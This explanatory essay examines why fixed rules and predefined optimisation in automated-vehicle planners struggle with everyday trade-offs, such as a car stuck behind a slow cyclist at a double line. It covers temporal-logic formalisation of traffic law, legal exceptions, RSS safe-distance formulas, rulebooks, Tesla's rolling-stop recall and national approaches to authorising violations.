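# Why fixed rules and predefined optimisation in automated vehicles struggle with real-time ethical trade-offs

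## How an automated vehicle chooses a manoeuvre

In an automated vehicle, software does the driving, with or without a person ready to take over. The software keeps choosing a trajectory, which is a planned path with a speed at each moment, usually covering the next few seconds. Most of these choices are easy. Some are hard because people want a driver to hurt nobody, get somewhere, obey traffic law and behave roughly as others on the road expect, and those aims can conflict on an ordinary street.

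Engineers have traditionally settled such conflicts before the drive. In a rule-based system, designers write conditions that fix the vehicle's response. In predefined optimisation, they choose objectives and weight each one, and the software looks for the trajectory with the best score. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues write in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025) that automated vehicles "typically rely on" these two methods, and that both have trouble balancing safety, efficiency, law and social expectations as a situation changes. The word "typically" is partly out of date for vehicles on the road in 2026, since Waymo and Tesla both use a neural network to produce the trajectory.

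### From sensors to steering

The classic design is a chain of programs, each feeding the next. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes five such programs in its own software in *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (CleanTechnica, 2026). Localisation works out where the vehicle is. Perception identifies the objects around it, and prediction estimates what the people among them will do next. Planning selects a trajectory, and control turns it into steering, acceleration and braking.

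The chain runs quickly and covers only a short time ahead. In an older description of the Zoox system, Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*, the software predicts about eight seconds ahead and updates its predictions every tenth of a second. It weights each prediction by how likely it is and passes the full set to the planner.

The planner is the part of the software that selects the trajectory, and its selection settles any conflict between aims. It can use only the information that earlier stages supply. If those stages have no category for a cyclist who is waving the car past, the planner cannot respond to the wave.

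### A slow cyclist and a double line

Suryana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology built a small test case to score trajectories against the interests of the people affected. A car comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road with two 3.5-metre lanes and a speed limit of 30 km/h. A double solid line forbids overtaking, but there is no oncoming traffic. The car needs 12 minutes to travel one kilometre if it stays behind the cyclist, compared with 2 minutes at the speed limit.

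The case is based on a real event in which a Tesla running the Full Self-Driving Beta software stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road, while a human driver ahead crossed the line and passed the cyclist.

The car should overtake to make progress, but the law requires it to stay behind the cyclist. Safety doesn't clearly favour either manoeuvre. A car 1.8 metres wide that leaves 1.5 metres of clearance takes up 3.3 metres before counting the cyclist, so in a 3.5-metre lane it must either pass with less clearance or cross the line. Staying behind may also make the cyclist feel unsafe. Suryana and colleagues infer this from cited evidence that cyclists followed by a car for a long time speed up and leave less room at their side.

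Social expectation is the hardest of the four to determine, because the passenger, the cyclist and the drivers queueing behind may each expect something different. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which experts preferred the vehicle to overtake gently and return promptly to its lane. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert et al., 2025) reports interviews with 18 experts, 12 of them academics, about a version of the scene in which the passenger has an important meeting, the cyclist rides at half the car's speed, and the opposite lane is empty. The experts consistently put safety first and treated compliance with the rule as flexible, depending on the context. Such a small, specialised sample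 is weak evidence of what the public expects.

The cyclist case is an everyday ethical trade-off, meaning a routine driving choice in which safety, progress, law and social expectations cannot all be fully met. Stopping at an empty junction is another. Much of what regulators test involves no such trade-off. United Nations guidelines compare automated vehicles with a "competent and careful" human driver in situations such as another car cutting in. Suryana and colleagues call such cases ethically straightforward because everyone gains if the vehicle brakes in time.

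### Why attention moved away from trolley problems

For years, the best-known ethical question about automated vehicles was whom they should hit in a crash. This question came from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. The Moral Machine project at MIT adapted it into a large survey of preferences about crashes.

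Suryana and colleagues summarise several philosophers' objections to focusing on trolley cases. Patrick Lin argued that the ethical problems of driving extend far beyond rare either-or crashes and call for flexible judgement about context. Sven Nyholm objected that a trolley case fixes the outcome of each option in advance, whereas a driver deals with probabilities that change from second to second. Johannes Himmelreich drew attention to ordinary situations such as a pedestrian crossing with poor visibility, where slowing down protects anyone who may be crossing but delays other people even if no one is.

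These small cases matter more than they seem to, because an engineer who permits or forbids crossing a double line decides for every vehicle that runs the software, whereas a human driver decides for one car on one occasion.

The relevance of trolley problems to automated vehicles is still disputed. Suryana and colleagues count the philosopher Geoff Keeling among the critics of trolley problems, but his 2020 article, *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends their relevance. His view deserves to be taken seriously because an event that almost no individual driver will ever meet can occur regularly across a fleet. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) refers to "one in a million events" that its vehicles deal with every week. Few of those will be dilemmas about whom to hit, and fewer still will leave time for a choice,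 but a developer that has considered only everyday cases involving cyclists and double lines has not decided how the vehicle should handle such dilemmas. The stronger argument for starting with everyday cases is that they happen constantly and the software already resolves each of them somehow.

### Planning by conditions

The older way to resolve them is a set of if-then rules, often a state machine, which is a list of modes with conditions for moving between them. For the cyclist, the modes might be "follow the lane", "follow a slower road user" and "overtake". A designer might let the car enter the overtaking mode only if the oncoming lane is clear, the view ahead is long enough and vehicles may cross the line. On the cyclist's road, crossing the line is prohibited for the whole kilometre, so the car follows the cyclist for 12 minutes.

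Joining the conditions with "and" is a value judgement. A designer could have added an exception for a road user who has stayed below 10 km/h for a minute. That would be a different judgement about how much delay justifies an illegal crossing, and every car would apply it the same way, even on roads where it was a mistake.

Sometimes the judgement is built into the map data. Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses a yes-or-no map tag to record whether a vehicle may change lanes across each line. Its documentation follows Japanese law, under which a solid yellow line between lanes prohibits a lane change and a solid white one does not. But where the mapmaker has left the tag out, the software permits crossing only dashed lines. It therefore prohibits lane changes across an untagged solid white line, even though the law allows them. This default is cautious and easy to defend, but it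 adds a minor traffic rule that no legislature passed.

Designers also need a rule for when no permitted option remains. In *Class Architecture and Overview*, an older document for Baidu's Apollo platform, the planner sends the same emergency-stop signal whether the vehicle has hit something or "cannot obey traffic rules", which is also a design choice.

Many conditions depend on a quantity that the software can only estimate, so they need a threshold. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for handling events that designers can foresee but whose timing they can't predict, such as another car cutting in. A reactive planner waits until it can reliably infer the event, then switches to a prepared fallback. The paper gives 0.95 as an illustrative probability above which the software treats the cut-in as settled. Someone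 has to choose this threshold, and lowering it makes the car brake for more drivers who were never going to cut in, while raising it delays braking for those who were.

### Planning by scores

Alternatively, the software can compare many trajectories. It discards those that break a hard constraint, a condition that a trajectory must meet to be considered. It then scores the rest with a cost function and chooses the one with the lowest score.

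Suryana and colleagues describe a complete planner of this kind in their supervision paper. Its first stage builds a route out of short, precomputed movements, using a search method called A\*, and minimises

$$J_{\text{path}} = w_1 J_{\text{length}} + w_2 J_{\text{smoothness}} + w_3 J_{\text{clearance}} + w_4 J_{\text{rule}}$$

The four terms penalise paths that are long, jerky or too close to obstacles, and paths through areas that traffic rules prohibit. Each weight $w$ sets how much its term counts. The larger $w_4$ is, the less readily the planner crosses the double line, and at very large values it hardly ever does.

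The terms the designers left out matter as much as the weights, and this formula has no term for time. A car that drives slowly behind a cyclist covers no extra distance, so a ten-minute delay does not affect the calculation at this stage. In the Delft design, a separate supervisory layer accounts for the delay and can trigger a new plan.

The second stage is model predictive control, or MPC. Here the software solves a small optimisation problem over a short horizon, carries out the first step of the answer, and then solves the problem again from the new position. In outline, it looks for the control inputs $u_t$ (acceleration and steering) that give

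$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} J(x_t, u_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \;\; x_t \in X_{\text{safe}}, \;\; u_t \in U$$

The state $x_t$ holds the car's position, heading and speed, and $f$ models how the car moves. $X_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of states that the designers count as safe, and $U$ is the set of inputs that the car can physically carry out. The cost $J$ in the Delft controller penalises straying from the reference path, errors in heading and speed, large control inputs and sudden changes in them. This stage is good at following a path smoothly, but it will not initiate overtaking, because $J$ penalises leaving the reference path.

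Suppose the planner has a short horizon of eight seconds and its designers do reward progress. The car would cover about 11 metres in that time behind the cyclist, compared with about 67 metres at 30 km/h. The planner therefore weighs about 56 metres of lost progress against the penalty for crossing the line, and a minute later it makes the same comparison. A human driver would become less patient over time, but fixed weights produce the same decision in the eleventh minute as in the first unless someone adds a term that grows with waiting time.

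More elaborate versions of MPC account for uncertainty about what other people will do. In the branching form that Zheng and colleagues call proactive, the software plans a shared first stretch, then a separate continuation for each thing that might happen. Behind the cyclist, it could plan to edge out for a better view, with one branch that completes the pass and another that drops back if a car appears. The planner must keep the probability of staying safe at or above $1 - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a risk tolerance that the method's user sets. Branching lets a car drive less cautiously at the same level of risk, but it does not help decide how large $\epsilon$ should be or whether a ten-minute delay justifies crossing a double line.

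Practical planners often mix conditions and scores. According to 42HOW's *Analysis of Baidu Apollo 7.0 Planning Algorithm Framework (Dry Goods)*, that version of Baidu's open-source software first decides whether to change lanes or borrow the neighbouring one, then uses that decision to generate a region for the car to drive in, and finally optimises a path inside the region. If the first step rules out borrowing the oncoming lane, the optimiser never scores an overtaking path that uses it, even a good one. Designers can also rank their objectives, so that a lower one counts only when the higher ones are tied. If lane law ranks above progress, no delay, however long, would justify breaking it.

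### What the fleets on the road run

Companies publish little about how their planners trade off competing aims, and what they publish is partly marketing. It is still enough to test the claim about fixed rules.

Waymo has given the most detail about how its vehicles choose a manoeuvre. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large neural network, the Waymo Foundation Model, that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. Engineers train the driving model partly by reinforcement learning, in which it drives in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. A smaller version runs on the vehicle. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, helps with unusual scenes. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear, where the sensible choice is to turn around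 or take another route.

A separate layer on the vehicle then verifies each trajectory. In its August 2026 account, Waymo says this layer checks plans against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". The company also calls the layer "AI-based", so it is more than a list of if-then rules. Waymo presents the arrangement as an answer to the weakness of a single network that goes straight from camera images to steering. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

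Tesla, by contrast, has abandoned hand-written planning. It now uses one network that takes in camera video and other sensor data and outputs the next steering and acceleration. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a reason close to the Delft researchers' criticism. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), he said that Tesla used to build explicit modules and found that "codifying human values is really difficult". He showed a car steering into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A cost function would need one penalty for driving through the puddle and another for entering the oncoming lane, and the right penalties depend on how far the driver can see.

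According to Elluswamy's *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), by June 2026 that software was driving robotaxis with nobody at the wheel in three Texas cities, and Tesla had shipped self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles worldwide. Each car has two computers that run copies of the network and cross-check each other, which protects against a hardware failure more than against a bad judgement that both copies share. Elluswamy has also called these everyday choices "mini-trolley problems", in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, and claimed that a network trained on human driving learns human values. His puddle video shows that the network can make one such choice well, but not how often it does. The cyclist incident is weak evidence about the current software, since the Beta name belongs to older releases.

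Zoox discloses less and, in the text that CleanTechnica reprinted, does not say whether its planner is learned, hand-written or a mixture. It does describe the five-part chain, along with an independent collision check that uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether a planned trajectory is safe. In particularly complex situations, a Zoox vehicle can request guidance from a remote worker, such as approval of another route, but the software remains responsible for the driving.

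Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service in China, has moved towards learned models. A case study in *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, published by the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that Apollo Go rebuilt its software around a foundation model called ADFM. Baidu Apollo's product page, *Apollo Automotive Robot*, says that human driving data helps the system generate "more natural and safer trajectories" and that a six-layer fallback strategy helps it reach a safe state. The page does not explain how the planner chooses among those trajectories, and the older open-source code does not reliably show what the robotaxis run now.

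So "typically" fits many published planners and the older Apollo software, but not how Tesla's network and Waymo's driving model produce a trajectory. Nobody outside Zoox or Baidu can say whether it fits their planners. But learned planners also depend on decisions that people made beforehand. Waymo uses rewards and penalties in training, so someone has to decide how heavily to penalise an illegal crossing relative to a long delay. According to Elluswamy, Tesla's engineers select a small, useful part of the fleet's vast driving data for training, and that selection affects which habits the network learns. Where a hard check follows the learned planner, a fixed rule can still block the planned trajectory. A network trained on human driving might well generate a trajectory that passes the cyclist, but Waymo has not published whether its validation layer would let a car cross a double line to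 do so.

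## Traffic law written as fixed rules

To check a trajectory against traffic law, software needs the law in a form it can evaluate. Even the ban on crossing a solid line takes several steps to convert, and at each step an engineer has to decide something that the legal text leaves open. This should be one of the easier rules to convert, because it is short, the paint is visible, and at any moment a car is either across the line or it isn't.

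### From legal text to a constraint

The first step is to work out what the rule covers. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, had a language model translate German rules into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then clauses. One rule forbids drivers to overtake in the oncoming lane on a road with a solid white line. The model had to supply background that every driver knows, for example that the line separates opposing traffic. Its clause prohibits overtaking when seven conditions all hold, including that both vehicles are in the same lane, the next lane carries oncoming traffic, and the driver is using that lane to overtake.

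The test set had 20 rules, all derived from German court decisions about this one road marking. The best prompt produced 15 correct translations, and two simpler methods produced 12 and 11. Those are small differences on a small set, and the model, GPT-4.1, is well behind those of late 2026. A better model would not change how much German courts have had to spell out about what a solid line means, and a planner that contains only the sentence from the traffic code lacks those details.

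Next, the rule needs a notion of time, because a planner has to judge a whole trajectory and not a single moment. Engineers usually turn to temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, put traffic laws into the form

$$\varphi = G(p \Rightarrow q)$$

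where $G$ means "always", $p$ is the condition that triggers the law and $q$ is what the vehicle must then do. For the solid line, $p$ is "the line beside the lane is solid" and $q$ is "the car does not cross it". The formula assigns 1 to a trajectory that complies throughout and 0 to any other.

Such formulas are easy to get wrong. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) includes a formula for the same ban, applied to a simulated car. If $A$ stands for crossing a solid line from the right lane to the left, and $B$ for crossing it from left to right, the printed formula has the structure $G(\neg A \lor B)$, which forbids only $A$. Forbidding both requires $G\,\neg(A \lor B)$. The error is probably a misplaced bracket in the paper and not a fault in the software, since the accompanying description covers both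 directions.

Liu and colleagues use the symbol $\lor$ for "and", although it almost always means "or". If an engineer copied their red-light formula and read the symbol in the usual way, the car would not pass a green traffic light.

The third step is to say what "cross" means in metres. Take the Delft road from the previous section, with a lane 3.5 metres wide and a car 1.8 metres wide. Let $y_t$ be the distance at time $t$ from the outer edge of the lane to the middle of the car. The car stays on its own side if

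$$y_t + 0.9 \le 3.5 \quad \text{for every } t$$

so the middle of the car can be at most 2.6 metres from the edge. No passing trajectory can satisfy this and also leave the cyclist 1.5 metres of clearance. The designer also has to decide whether wing mirrors count, and whether a tyre on the paint is already a crossing.

Finally, the formula becomes a hard constraint. Liu and colleagues designed a backup planner that takes over when a learned planner is about to break a law. It rules out unlawful trajectories before comparing the rest, so the time saved by passing the cyclist cannot affect its choice.

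The 0-or-1 answer is also the same for a tyre on the line for half a second and a kilometre in the oncoming lane. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of the field, describes versions of temporal logic that return a number instead. For the solid line, that number could be the remaining margin, $2.6 - y_t$. The margin shows how large a crossing is, but it does not help to determine whether the crossing is justified or reckless.

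### Exceptions

The British Highway Code has a rule for almost exactly the Delft situation. Rule 165, in *Using the road 159 to 203*, forbids crossing double white lines to overtake when the nearer line is solid, and refers to Rule 129. Rule 129, which the official bulletin *Lines and lane markings on the road* reproduces, allows a driver to cross, if necessary and if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a cycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less.

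On an equally empty British road with these markings, a driver could lawfully overtake the Delft cyclist, who is riding well below that speed. If an automated vehicle waited behind the cyclist there for 12 minutes, it would do so because somebody had left an exception out of its rules, not because making progress conflicted with the law.

Exceptions are easily lost. An engineer who formalised Rule 165 but overlooked the cross-reference would miss this one. The British government's summary of the January 2022 changes to *The Highway Code* mentions only cyclists and horse riders, so a car programmed from it would wait behind parked vans. Autoware's yes-or-no map tag for lane changes cannot express a permission that applies only when passing something slower than 16 km/h.

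Logic can express it. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, worked out how to translate rules of the type "do X, unless Y, in which case Z". The translation is

$$(\neg Y \Rightarrow X) \land (Y \Rightarrow Z)$$

For example, a care robot should open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them anyway. The "in which case" clauses matter because "unless" alone specifies only what the robot should do when the exception doesn't apply.

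If we leave aside turning into side roads and driveways, Rule 129 becomes something like

$$G\big(\text{cross} \Rightarrow \text{necessary} \land \text{clear} \land (\text{stationary} \lor (\text{listed} \land v \le 16 \text{ km/h}))\big)$$

where $v$ is the speed of whoever is ahead and "listed" means a cycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle. This is a much better rule than the plain ban. It still has sharp edges, since a cyclist at 17 km/h does not qualify and neither does a slow tractor, however long the queue behind it.

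It also leaves "clear" undefined. Suppose the car passes at 30 km/h and has to gain 20 metres on the cyclist before returning to its lane. If the cyclist is doing 5 km/h, this takes about 3 seconds, and the car and an oncoming vehicle also doing 30 km/h would together cover about 48 metres. If the cyclist is doing 16 km/h, it takes about 5 seconds and they would cover about 86 metres, or about 114 metres if the oncoming driver is doing 50 km/h. So the designer has to choose how much speeding by oncoming drivers to allow for, plus a margin, and a more cautious choice means that the car uses the exception less often.

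Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, note that drivers in Germany generally may not cross a solid line but may in certain situations, such as when something blocks their lane. They trained a simulated car to use this exception. The car normally receives a full penalty for leaving its lane, but when it approaches an obstacle, the software multiplies that penalty by 0.1, which makes going around the obstacle worthwhile.

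This setup has two limitations. The simulator signalled to the car when there was an obstacle, whereas a real vehicle would have to recognise one and distinguish a broken-down van from a van in a queue. The same switch also cuts the penalty for leaving the road to a tenth of its value, although the legal exception that the car was meant to learn covers only crossing the line.

Other exceptions exist only in practice. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) describes a driver stuck behind a truck while people unload furniture from it, with a continuous line on one side and a sidewalk on the other. A driver who strictly obeyed the rules could wait for hours if the vehicle ahead had broken down. But nobody would blame a driver who waited a reasonable time and then crossed the line safely, and a police officer might order the driver to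 do so. An engineer can add this exception too, once somebody decides how many minutes are reasonable.

Formalising a whole traffic code by hand takes a great deal of expert labour, and the formal rules need revising whenever the law changes. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) covers only rules for dual carriageways, and Manas and colleagues report that starting with a subset is common.

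Language models could do some of this work. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and trained a small model to label each one with the traffic situations it applies to. The model found about 95% of the correct labels, but roughly a quarter of the labels it assigned were wrong. Without this training, about four in five were wrong. Labelling errors can lead a car to break a law that applies or obey one that doesn't.

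### Vague words become numbers

Traffic laws use some terms without listing the conditions under which they apply. *LawBreaker* (2022) presents a tool for testing automated vehicles against traffic law and covers China's national regulations. Its developers could not express some of the laws at all, and they had to choose a specific reading of vague ones. For an article on who goes first at a junction without traffic lights, they used a variable that is true whenever a vehicle with priority is ahead. The formula is short and faithful to the text only because the code that sets the variable has to do the hard part, determining whether such a vehicle is there.

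British traffic law relies heavily on terms that require judgement. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) explains that the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to drive without "due care" or without "reasonable consideration" for others. A court compares the driver with a competent and careful one and takes into account what the driver knew. Someone who keeps to the speed limit in terrible weather can still be guilty. This works for people because a court judges each case afterwards, with the details available. An automated vehicle's planner has to make the judgement in advance, so its designers generally replace terms like "due care" with numbers.

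Manas and colleagues collect several examples of how researchers have chosen these numbers. One group allowed 5% above the speed limit to match how police enforce it. Another analysed hundreds of lane changes by human drivers to determine how much sideways movement counts as interfering with someone. A third interpreted the German requirement to keep a "sufficient" distance using court decisions and a German rule of thumb to leave half the speedometer reading in metres.

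The best-known formula for a safe distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. It considers the worst case for a car following another. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car goes on accelerating for a short response time and only then starts to brake. The rear car must leave a gap of at least

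$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r \rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2 b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_f} \right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, $b_r$ is the least braking it will then apply, and $b_f$ is the front car's hardest braking. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the fourth subtracts the front car's braking distance. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

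Suppose both cars are travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s² during it, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap is $7 + 0.4 + 30.0 - 12.3 \approx 25$ metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 20.0 and the gap is about 15 metres.

| Way of fixing a "safe distance" at 14 m/s | Gap |
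| --- | --- |
| Two seconds behind the car in front | 28 m |
| Half the speedometer reading in metres | 25 m |
| RSS, rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | 25 m |
| RSS, rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 15 m |

The 10-metre difference between the last two rows comes entirely from an assumption about braking. With the longer gap, other drivers will keep moving into the space, and the car will have to drop back each time. A lane would also carry fewer cars, about 1,700 an hour compared with about 2,560 for the shorter gap, if every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the required gap.

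The shorter gap relies on hard braking, which is unpleasant for passengers, risky for whoever is behind, and perhaps impossible on a wet road. If a car keeps a 15-metre gap but can only brake at 4 m/s², in the worst case it hits the stationary car in front at about 32 km/h.

Choosing the number that goes into the code means trading safety against progress, but the resulting constraint no longer looks like a trade-off. The technical standard IEEE 2846 lists the kinds of assumption that safety models such as RSS should state, but it leaves the values open. RSS at least makes its assumptions explicit, so anyone can see that $b_r$ is 4 or 6 and argue about it, which is harder to do with a phrase like "sufficient distance".

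### When two rules cannot both hold

Even precise rules can conflict. If an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind an automated vehicle in a narrow street, one rule may require the vehicle to make way while another forbids it to drive on the pavement. If the only free space is on the pavement, no trajectory satisfies both. A planner like the older Apollo one, which sends an emergency-stop signal when it cannot obey traffic rules, would then stop in front of the ambulance.

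The law gives little guidance on whether a driver may mount the kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass. Reed and colleagues point to section 34 of the Road Traffic Act, which restricts driving on footpaths but protects a driver who can prove to a court that the purpose was to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. There is hardly any case law on how far this protection extends. The Highway Code advises drivers not to mount the kerb for emergency vehicles. A careful driver might reasonably do it anyway, slowly and after checking for pedestrians, and trust that nobody will prosecute.

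An engineer could write an exception for ambulances, but it would need its own conditions about speed, pedestrians and kerb height, and the next conflict between rules would need another exception. Reed and colleagues argue that nobody can anticipate every such situation. Ranking the rules, so that a lower one gives way to a higher one, avoids having to list every conflict, but somebody still has to choose the ranking.

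### Who may authorise a violation

If a vehicle sometimes ought to break a rule, someone must have the authority to decide when, and countries have given that authority to different people.

Britain sets a general standard and leaves individual choices to companies and regulators. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not demand perfect compliance, since a vehicle drives itself "legally" if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Ministers must also issue a statement of safety principles that aims for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. The government began collecting evidence for the principles in 2025 and has been bringing the Act into force in stages, with the full system due in the second half of 2027. The general standard applies to driving as a whole and does not determine whether a particular car may cross a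 particular line. A fleet could have an excellent crash record while handling slow cyclists badly every day.

German law, by contrast, has had a procedure for individual cases since July 2021. An autonomous vehicle must obey traffic law on its own. If it can continue only by breaking that law, it must enter a minimal-risk condition, usually by stopping somewhere safe. It then proposes manoeuvres to its "technical supervision", a person who can approve one remotely. Even with approval, the vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone.

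This procedure works well for a blocked lane, because a person who can see the scene makes the exception and there is a record of who made it. But it starts only when the vehicle cannot continue lawfully. Behind the Delft cyclist, the vehicle can lawfully continue at 5 km/h, so on the wording of the law the supervisor would have nothing to approve.

California deals with violations after they happen. Since July 1, 2026, a 2024 law has allowed police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a vehicle with nobody at the wheel appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants the permits to operate. The law does not authorise any violations. An officer who sees a robotaxi cross a solid line to get around a fallen branch can choose to ignore the violation, as with a human driver, but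 the company cannot count on that when it writes the software.

Reed and colleagues want legislatures to make these choices openly and in advance. They propose an "ethical goal function", a mathematical description of what society considers good and bad driving. Officials would draw it up with the public, test it in simulation and revise it with experience. An international body would provide the framework, each country would set its own values, and an elected minister would answer for them. A vehicle would then use the function to compare the expected harm of obeying a rule with that of breaking it, and would mount the kerb or exceed the speed limit if breaking the rule scored better. Manufacturers could still make their cars sporty or comfortable within the limits set by the function.

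With an official function, companies would no longer decide privately how much an illegal crossing matters. However, the function would still be a predefined optimisation, its weights would be just as hard to choose, and a mistake in it would affect every brand at once. Public consultation may not produce a clear answer either. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) consulted the public about a self-driving bus in *Self-driving but guided by people*, and their workshops and survey gave conflicting results on whether the bus should ever break a rule. As of late 2026, an official function remains a research proposal, and Britain's safety principles are the nearest official counterpart.

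### A violation written into the software

In October 2020 Tesla made its own exception to the stop-sign rule by releasing a feature that let cars with its Full Self-Driving Beta software roll through junctions where every approach has a stop sign. According to the recall report Tesla later filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the feature worked only if the driver had enabled it, the car was moving at no more than 5.6 mph (9 km/h), and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also had to have good visibility and detect no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

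In early 2022, after meetings with the regulator, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the feature with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature, but the regulator was concerned that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash.

This exception was fairly careful, with a threshold for each risk, and many human drivers roll through empty junctions under worse conditions. Police usually miss or ignore these violations, but Tesla had written the violation into software and distributed it to thousands of cars. The recall suggests that a US manufacturer cannot justify a programmed violation by pointing to common human practice, even where the practice seems harmless.

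It also shows an advantage of explicit rules, because the regulator could point to a specific feature and Tesla could switch it off. If a neural network had learned the same behaviour from recordings of human drivers, there would have been no setting to change, and engineers would have had to find the behaviour in testing and train it away.

### The case for fixed rules

Explicit rules are also easier to update than a trained network. Liu and colleagues built their backup planner for this reason, and one of their test cases is a temporary lane reserved for the Beijing Winter Olympics. Retraining a driving model for a restriction that lasts a few weeks makes little sense when adding one formula is quick. Jian and colleagues argue that automated vehicles commit many violations because most models learn to drive from data without being given the law explicitly. This is hard to verify from outside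 the companies, but it is a plausible reason to check even a very good learned planner's output against the law.

Rules also make it possible to audit a vehicle. A monitor can check each formula during the drive and record which one the car broke, when, and by how much. Manas and colleagues give the example of a log entry showing that a car crossed a lane boundary by 0.2 metres to avoid an obstacle. They also describe rule checkers that researchers have mathematically proved correct, and note that a formal planner can identify which rules conflicted when it could not satisfy them all.

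When people are hurt, a court deciding liability will want to know why the car did what it did, and a written rule with a known threshold gives lawyers something definite to examine. The company may be able to use that rule in its defence, but the rule can also be evidence that the violation was deliberate, as with the rolling stops.

A fixed rule also ensures equal treatment, since it gives a cyclist the same clearance whether or not the passenger is late for a meeting. In a British consultation that Reed and colleagues review, respondents who could imagine an automated vehicle speeding for safety still did not want it to speed because a passenger asked. Others worried that any tolerance above the limit would become the new limit. This is a serious objection to flexible rules, because a fleet operator would use the whole tolerance whenever that was profitable.

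Predictability is a more complicated argument for fixed rules. People can plan around a car that always stops at a red light. Saarinen (2024), in *Ethical autonomous vehicles*, found that participants preferred a rule-based vehicle partly because others would know in advance how it decides. This was a master's thesis based on five interviews about unavoidable crashes. However, a car that behaves consistently may still be hard for other drivers to predict. Reed and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which other vehicles hit automated vehicles from behind 4.8 times as often as they hit human-driven ones. The study's author suspected that this was partly because of where and when the automated vehicles stopped at junctions. Drivers behind them presumably expected ordinary human behaviour, including some that is not strictly legal.

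These arguments are strongest for rules with clear conditions, such as red lights and reserved lanes, and for using rules to check a plan produced by other means. They are weaker where the law depends on discretion, because a fixed rule then enforces an engineer's reading of the law. Mathematical proof does not remove this problem, since a checker that provably enforced $G(\neg A \lor B)$ would let every car cross the solid line from left to right.

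## Ranking the rules in strict order of priority

If making way for an ambulance ranks above staying off the pavement, the car in the narrow street mounts the kerb. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of ranking into a general method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company within the car-parts supplier Aptiv, and used the method on its cars.

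### What a rulebook contains

A rulebook is a set of rules together with an order of priority among them. Each rule is a function

$$r : \Xi \to \mathbb{R}_{\ge 0}$$

where $\Xi$ is the set of possible outcomes. An outcome $x$ includes the movements of everyone in the scene. If $r(x) = 0$, the outcome complies fully with the rule, and larger numbers mean worse violations.

If the function scored each violation only as 0 or 1, a car that had to speed for a moment would have no reason to slow down again. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues prefer to count the time spent above the limit, or to multiply that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes. Their method has no hard constraints, so if every option is bad, the car takes the least bad one.

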